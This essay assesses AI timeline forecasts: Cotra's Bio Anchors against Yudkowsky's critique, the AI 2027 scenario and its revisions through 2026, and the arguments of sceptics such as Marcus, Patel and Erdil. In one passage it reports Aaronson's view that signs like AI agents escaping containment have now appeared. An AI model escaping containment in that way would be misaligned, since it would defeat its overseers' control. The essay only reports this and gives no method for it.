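Even if biology is useless as a guide, it doesn't follow that 2050 is too late. Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents make this objection, and he concedes that it has some merit. He then makes two separate claims, that the biological estimate provides very little information about timing and that his own view of AI suggests the timelines are too long. So he got the direction right based on a view of AI that the critique only partly sets out.

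Yudkowsky mostly expected researchers to replace the current approach with a more efficient one. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of the time, would stop improving much at about the level of GPT-4. Alexander judges that researchers have not made such a change and that scaling has mostly continued to work. Yudkowsky was therefore right about the direction but largely wrong about how it would come about.

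*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes this. It argues that letting models think for longer before answering was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4 with probably less than ten times the training computation. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the change too small to count, and a commenter on the reply estimates it was worth about two years of progress. Yudkowsky never said how large a change had to be, so nobody can settle whether this one fulfils his prediction.

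Alexander's more generous reading is that AGI comes before 2050, either because deep learning succeeds quickly or because researchers, facing a 30-year wait, find something better. This is a good argument for an earlier date, but Cotra had made much the same one in 2020, when she wrote that developers might take her route "or any cheaper route". They disagreed mainly about how much earlier it should make the forecast.

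Yudkowsky's best argument was about the halving time. If algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years, they became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computation used in 2021 should then have been able to match any AI result of 2021. That seemed absurd to him, because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep.

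This check tested the input that later proved wrong, suggested a correction in the right direction, and could have been done by Cotra in 2020. It does not show what the rate should have been, because Cotra treated steady improvement separately from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, and the rise of deep learning was partly a breakthrough. Yudkowsky did not propose a faster rate either, and recommended discarding the whole model. Kokotajlo changed the model's inputs to ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that a method that can give either 2030 or 2050 lets people choose inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this, but said that working with the model had changed his own intuitions.

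Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", the half-joking rule that forecasters always place powerful AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away, which is a reason to check whether she unconsciously rounded towards a respectable number. But it is weak evidence of a mistake, because an honest calculation could also give 30 years. Karnofsky noted that his own median was 40 years away and that several people who had used the report had medians of 15 years or less.

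Yudkowsky's earlier record matters because he asks people to trust his general view of AI. As a teenager he hoped to see superintelligence by 2005, and he had a T-shirt reading "Singularity 2005". He now says the right answer then was "I don't know". Critics also cite his belief, in his late teens and early twenties, that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. However, the critic who collected such examples admitted to cherry-picking them. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, said its researchers collectively assigned a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by 2035.

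Yudkowsky's later statements suggest earlier dates. Besides his bet with Bryan Caplan, he has bet on the prediction market Manifold, at probabilities of up to 40%, that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. In 2023 he wrote about parents who feared that their daughter, who was losing her first tooth, would not live to grow up. A commenter estimated his median at 2029 from such remarks, with a very wide range on both sides, but Yudkowsky has never endorsed that figure.

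Someone who has expected early AI since the 1990s would probably have called a 2050 median too late whatever the evidence in 2021. That he was right about the direction is therefore only modest evidence that he read the 2021 evidence well. The check on the halving time is much better evidence, because anyone can follow it without trusting him.

### Faults visible in 2020 and faults visible only later

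The thin research on algorithms was the clearest fault a reader could have found in 2020, since Cotra acknowledged it herself. The fixed rates were equally visible. A good reviewer would have asked for a range of rates and limits, and for a test of how far the early probabilities moved when both changed together. Cotra let readers adjust the inputs, but that was a poor substitute for running the test and reporting the results.

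The way she combined her evidence was also open to criticism from the start. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022), was of its "ecumenical" approach. The evolution anchor is the easiest part to criticize, because Cotra estimated it by treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that anyone who keeps such an anchor has lost touch with reality, and that the other estimates are therefore suspect too. The anchor had little direct effect on the forecast, though. Even if it added nothing to the chances before 2050, removing it would raise the figure for 2036 only from 17% to 19%, and the figure for 2050 from 47% to 52%.

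Adjusting for caution was a less obvious fault. Cotra's argument about cheaper routes implied that the model's probabilities were likely to be too low, and some of her technical advisers believed that they were. She still used them as a central estimate, and admitted that she had mentally combined many considerations that a more careful analysis would have treated separately. Karnofsky later said that both of them tended to adjust towards later dates because people who predict dramatic change bear a burden of proof. That is a poor reason to change a probability, though it may be sensible when trying to persuade sceptics. A commenter told him that the burden arguably reverses when people are deciding what to do, since those who prepare too late may have no second chance.

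In 2020, Cotra could not see how fast algorithms were actually improving. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by modern standards, and progress on the hardest tasks has been much faster. Cotra had considered whether image recognition was a misleading guide, but concluded that it probably made progress look too fast. She also could not have known that scaling would keep working so well, or that models would gain so much from longer thinking.

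*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* ends by judging the two forecasters on results: "The proof of a forecast is in whether it was correct." Cotra loses by that standard, assuming AGI arrives as early as most forecasters now expect. Judged on the evidence available in 2020, she deserves criticism for giving too little probability to the early 2030s and doing too little work on algorithms. A careful reviewer at the time could have moved her median perhaps four or five years earlier, but would have had little basis for moving it to 2030.

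## AI 2027 and its sceptics, judged in 2025 and again in 2026

Opinion of AI 2027 changed twice in about eighteen months, whereas opinion took several years to turn against Cotra's forecast. In spring 2025 many readers took AI 2027 as the leading case for short timelines. By January 2026 newspapers were describing its lead author as backing away from it, and by November the authors again expected the crucial step in 2027. Each time, the sceptics' reputation moved the opposite way, though the scenario's text and the main arguments against it hardly changed.

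### What the scenario predicted

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are unreliable in 2025 and improve through 2026. In 2027 its AI programmers become good enough to speed up AI research, and AI passes the human level around mid-year. In Scott Alexander's launch announcement, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, superintelligence follows by early 2028 and AI automates most of the economy by about 2029.

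Alexander asked in the same post whether the group expected things to move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and the others' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as a scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. The group kept the 2027 date because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

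The most likely year for AGI came before the median because delays have no upper limit. As of April 2025, AGI could not arrive much earlier than 2027, but it could arrive in 2035 or 2060. Those late possibilities make the median later without changing the most likely year.

The details were even less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the group chose what seemed most likely on the big questions and then had to fill in specifics, such as the AI's exact goals, which he gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A scenario can follow the most likely outcome at every step and still be unlikely as a whole, since five independent outcomes with a 60% chance each all happen only about 8% of the time.

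In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of its median forecasts. There, "AGI" means top-expert-dominating AI. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
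| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he started the draft, but 2027 was only his mode when he published it. Lifland's median was never close to 2027. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast released with the scenario, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the group's other forecasters expected.

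### How later dates became a failure

Some of the authors' reasons for moving their timelines later reflect worse on their April 2025 work than others. Lifland moved his later in July 2025, after the group corrected errors in its timelines model and METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The model already contained those errors in April, and outside critics found some of them, but the study didn't exist yet.

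The model had also left out the tendency of AI improvements to get harder to find. According to 80,000 Hours, including this pushed the group's dates back by one to two years. Economists had spent years studying the same tendency in other kinds of research, so a reviewer could have raised it on the day of publication.

In January 2026 the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers reported that the authors had delayed their forecast. The AI Futures Project replied that several articles had compared its old most likely year, which was Kokotajlo's, with the output of a new model. The model's website displayed results calculated from Lifland's inputs, and reporters took them for Kokotajlo's view. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year.

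Kokotajlo's median had actually moved later by about two and a half years. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still gave the shift as seven years, from 2027 to 2034. By then the group had been moving its dates earlier for six months.

Even a correct headline would have supported only a limited criticism. Kokotajlo's move to later dates shows that he came to think his April 2025 dates were too early, but it doesn't show that they were, because in January 2026 nobody yet knew when AGI would arrive.

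### Grading the first year

The scenario's short-range predictions provided firmer evidence. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised this to about 75%. Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
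| Leading company's valuation | $500bn in June 2025 | $500bn in October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38bn | About $65bn |

AI 2027's grade on METR's time horizon depends on which prediction a reviewer uses. The time horizon is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would take, that AI can complete at a given success rate. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had shown to readers, which contained an error. A reviewer should use the higher figure to grade the model and the lower one to grade what the public learned from the graph.

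The weakest result was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. An article on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. One reply was that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and people pay for AI that is useful. Another, from the AI Futures Project, was that the METR productivity study had appeared after the scenario. The study led the authors to lower their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the starting point. The study's timing excuses some of the reasoning, but the forecast of uplift was still wrong, and the scenario depends on uplift more than on anything else in the table.

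In February 2026, progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was close to what Kokotajlo's median required and well ahead of what Lifland's required, although the newspapers were treating both men as having missed. The scenario has AI passing the human level about 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median, taken as the middle of 2028, was about 39 months after publication, which implies an average pace of 69%. Lifland's median implies about 36%.

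This comparison assumes a steady pace, but progress in the scenario speeds up. The early chapters describe gradual improvement, which many people with longer timelines also expected. The scenario's distinctive claim is that progress suddenly accelerates in 2027, and grading its predictions for 2025 could not test that claim.

### The April 2026 update in five steps

The April 2026 change in timelines suits the five-step review because the AI Futures Project itemised its reasons. The forecast (step 1) was of when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would sooner dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group settled only in August that its dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the April figures may mix answers to two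 slightly different questions.

Most of the evidence (step 2) was public. METR had published a new version of its time horizon measure, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had all continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The group also cited the 65% grade and the fact that researchers at AI companies kept saying, in public and in private, that automated research was near.

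A list compiled by date would also include unfavourable items. In January, for example, 80,000 Hours had noted that AI was completing longer tasks partly by thinking for much longer, and that an hour of an agent's time could cost as much as an hour of an engineer's.

Some of these items do little to distinguish an early date from a late one (step 3). Researchers who already thought automation was near would probably have said so again whether the date was early or late. The group says it counts their statements because a complete absence of such researchers would have been a bad sign. That was a reason to give the statements some weight all along, but hardly a reason to change the forecast in April. The 65% grade also overlaps with the time horizon, which is one of the measures it is based on. The remaining evidence is the trend in the horizon and the growth in revenue.

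For step 4, a rough calculation shows where Kokotajlo's move came from. By April 2026, AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. At 2,000 working hours a year, three-year tasks were 11 doublings away, or about 60 months at 5.5 months per doubling. Shortening the doubling time to four months saves 16 months, and lowering the requirement to one-year tasks saves six more. The group's own model is more complicated, with a trend that speeds up, but this split suggests that most of the move came from measurements and perhaps a quarter to two-fifths from one man's impression of one AI model.

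Kokotajlo's overall update was modest. Suppose he had previously given automated coding a one in three chance of arriving by mid-2028. Raising that to one in two requires evidence with a Bayes factor of 2. A reviewer might give the fast trend an 80% chance of lasting until spring 2026 if automated coding was going to arrive by mid-2028, and a 45% chance if it wasn't, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.8. On those numbers, the update was about the right size. Someone who thinks the time horizon is a poor guide to real programming would have updated less.

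After the events of autumn 2026, the April update looks too cautious. If progress had instead stalled over the summer (the reversal in step 5), a reviewer could easily have written that the authors abandoned a year of caution as soon as a new model impressed them. The update is the same in both cases, and it was moderate and well documented, though one component was less firmly supported.

### The move back to 2027

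The November 2026 update is harder to judge because much of its evidence is private. It relies mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI assistance alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. Less than three months earlier, they had run their model with each forecaster's inputs. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

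When a measurement is this unlikely under a model, the model, the measurement or both may be wrong. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a figure if the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. Someone who believed the model's 4% should then put the probability of such a speed-up at 20%. Someone who doubted the model and started at 15% should now be at about 51%. How far to update in November therefore depended heavily on how much one had trusted the model in August, when the group was reporting more confidence in its forecasts.

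The measurement is also open to doubt. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic is estimated to be improving its models at about twice the old pace, but Lorica notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

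Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several trends directly and got dates for a superhuman AI researcher from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast does not depend entirely on the 1.7. But the trends overlap, and one of them uses employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which the group admits may be too high. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the evidence favoured earlier dates, but has little way to check how much earlier.

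The November forecast does not prove that the scenario was right, because it is a new forecast by the same people and 2027 has not happened yet. The group calculates that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario, but most of the other measures have run behind it.

### What the sceptics argued in 2025

The best sceptical arguments of 2025 did not require progress to stop. One was that agents were unreliable. In October, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explained on Patel's podcast why his timelines were much longer than those in AI 2027. FutureSearch reports that when Patel asked him what the bottlenecks were, Karpathy replied, "Actually making it work."

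He was right that agents were unreliable, but AI 2027 had predicted this too. Its chapter on mid-2025 describes agents as "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable", and jokes about the tasks they bungle. Since both sides expected unreliable agents in 2025, observing them gave a Bayes factor of about 1. The two sides disagreed about how long agents would stay unreliable.

Another argument was that benchmarks overstate usefulness. Patel remarked in 2025 that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. One possible reason was that AI models mostly don't learn on the job, whereas a new employee improves a great deal over the first few months. METR's finding that AI tools slowed programmers down was good evidence that benchmarks overstate usefulness, since the same models scored well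 on programming tests.

80,000 Hours collected two arguments against the central claim of AI 2027. The first is that most people at AI companies are not software engineers, so something else might hold research up even if programming were free and instant. The second is that improvements get harder to find, so a company might need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace. If so, AI could write 90% of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research. These arguments are testable, and METR's November report is evidence against them. It found that research was speeding up, with no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, that evidence comes from one company and mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

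Gary Marcus made a broader case in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), published in February 2025. He argued that roughly half a trillion dollars had been spent on the idea that scaling alone would lead to AGI, and that scaling had not done so. In an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he also argued that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". The claim about pure scaling is narrower than it sounds, because companies had already begun to add other methods, such as training on problems with checkable answers and letting models think for longer. The later success of these methods doesn't refute his claim about scaling alone, but it does count against anyone who inferred from the limits of scaling that AI progress was nearly over.

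### Two rounds of vindication

Many people drew that inference after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported disappointment with the model alongside warnings of a bubble, including a calculation that spending on data centres had contributed as much to US economic growth in the first half of the year as consumer spending. A reader of Marcus's newsletter told him that he had been "vindicated". 80,000 Hours describes a story spreading among journalists and academics that GPT-5 had shown progress had more or less stopped.

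Evidence available within months showed that this verdict was wrong. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. GPT-5 fell short of people's expectations, but it was in the middle of this faster trend.

A more careful sceptic could accept the index and still doubt that the pace would last, because so much of it came from giving models longer to think, and chips were scarce. 80,000 Hours set out this respectable argument but was not confident that it was right, because AI companies had so far always found something else to scale up when one method ran out. People who said progress would soon slow down got the same credit in autumn 2025, and the same blame in 2026, as people who said it had already stopped.

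In 2026 the sceptics faced the criticism instead. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have named some signs that it was time to panic, including AI agents escaping containment and AI solving Millennium Prize problems. He thinks those signs have now appeared. Anyone who wrote down such a test should stick to it. But Aaronson is describing what people would have agreed to, and hindsight can distort memories of that kind, so the criticism applies only to sceptics who made a dated statement.

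Others base the charge on revenue and METR's time horizon. Sceptics reply that an unexplained trend is no basis for prediction. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion in spring 2026. Another three years of that growth would take it to $9 trillion, and the sceptics are right that nobody should extrapolate that far. Still, revenue this high is evidence that AI is becoming widely useful, which was the point in dispute in 2025. It is weaker evidence that AGI is close, because a narrow product can also make a lot of money.

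### Sorting the sceptics' claims

Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy" is the clearest failure. The surveyed researchers' median was also decades too late, but a late median still allows some chance of an early date, while "pure fantasy" implies almost none. If the phrase meant a 1% chance, Marcus's forecast scored 2.8 bits worse than that of Todd, who gave 7% and calls his own forecast "woefully off".

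In October 2026, after OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might only exploit a field where a computer can check the answers. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system worked or how often it failed. These are fair questions about what the results imply, but they don't make the forecast right unless he had said beforehand that his doubts did not extend to such fields.

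Marcus was also right to doubt Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. He offered to bet Musk a million dollars against it, and Musk did not respond. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, doubts Musk's newer claim that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and says he has made the same offer. Being right about Musk's 2025 prediction earns a sceptic little credit against AI 2027, which did not predict such capable AI so early.

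The economic claim has held so far. Apart from the money companies spend on building it, AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. Todd and most other forecasters also expected this, and AI 2027 places most of the automation after superintelligence, yet sceptics often cite the lack of a large effect as evidence against short timelines. It does count against people who predicted mass unemployment by 2026.

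Other claims are still open. In late 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about ten tasks, some of which only exceptional people can do. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. These odds favour Marcus unless AI has more than a 91% chance of succeeding. If Brundage wins, people will probably call it a humiliation for Marcus, but his side of the bet implies only that he put the chance below 91%. A win for Marcus would tell us much more about Brundage's judgement, because Brundage had to be very confident to offer such terms.

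### Patel and Erdil

Patel changed his forecast a lot in November 2026, to superintelligence by 2030 at the latest. If his earlier view meant a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and his new one means 60%, he needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 6 to justify the change.

He argues in his article that the avalanche that hit mathematics will also hit AI development. By the standard he set in 2025, solving famous problems is more evidence that AI is impressive, which he had already granted. To justify a factor of 6, he needs evidence that AI's usefulness has caught up. The revenue figures provide some, and so does METR's report, which he cites, because speeding up research at a company is a practical use. He also needs a reason to think AI research resembles mathematics. Researchers can check some of their work quickly and automatically, such as whether a change makes training cheaper, but they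 can't so easily check whether a line of research is worth a year of effort. His change is reasonable if AI has become good at that kind of judgment too, and probably too large if it hasn't.

Two independent developments, each with a factor of about 2.5, would get him to 6. But progress in mathematics and faster research at Anthropic may both come from the same better models, and if so, he should give them a combined factor of rather less than 6.

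Erdil kept a median of 2040 for full automation. That would be stubborn if he had forecast in 2025 that AI would still be doing little for research laboratories in late 2026. It is easier to defend if he expected rapid gains on well-defined tasks and thought that the rest of the economy depends on other abilities. Epoch AI attributes the long timelines at Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded, partly to distrust of benchmarks. Someone with that view would already have expected part of METR's finding, because much of it concerns tasks with clear answers. Erdil should move his median earlier if AI does long, badly specified jobs without supervision, in many industries, at a price employers will pay. If that happens in 2027 and he stays at 2040, he should explain why.

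Erdil's position is also less extreme than his median suggests. If Kokotajlo gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a 55% chance, for example, and Erdil gives it 20%, then under logarithmic scoring Kokotajlo will outscore Erdil by about 1.5 bits if it happens and trail him by about 0.8 if it doesn't. Neither result would be enough to show that one man reasoned well and the other badly.

### "Right but early" and "right so far"

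When events seemed to be moving more slowly than AI 2027 had described, Kokotajlo and his colleagues could say that they had been right but early. Tetlock found experts using this defence after failed predictions, and it is often an excuse. Here it was legitimate, because they had announced in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his colleagues' medians were later. The defence would be weaker for Musk, who moved his date from 2025 to 2027 without having published the probability he gave to the years in between.

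Even when the defence is honest, a forecaster who uses it cannot claim full credit for both a bold date and a cautious distribution, because any probability given to later years is unavailable for earlier ones. Readers who remember the authors for the year in the title should not also praise them for Lifland's forecast of 2031.

Sceptics who expected AGI late can say they have been right so far, because it has not arrived. How much credit they deserve depends on how likely their opponents thought AGI was by now. If an AI 2027 author gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a sceptic gave it 1%, the sceptic's log score would be better by about a seventh of a bit if it had not arrived by then. The same test applies to the scenario's supporters when they say that events are on track. They can claim credit for predicting the growth in revenue and coding ability that has happened,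 but not yet for predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027.

Both defences are stronger when the person using them says in advance when they will expire. Marcus's bet sets a deadline of December 31, 2027 for one of his claims. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher has a similar horizon but assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies restrain AI development in 2027, the project could fairly say that events had not tested its forecast. It should specify now how large a slowdown would count, because by the end of 2027 everyone will know which threshold favours their own view.
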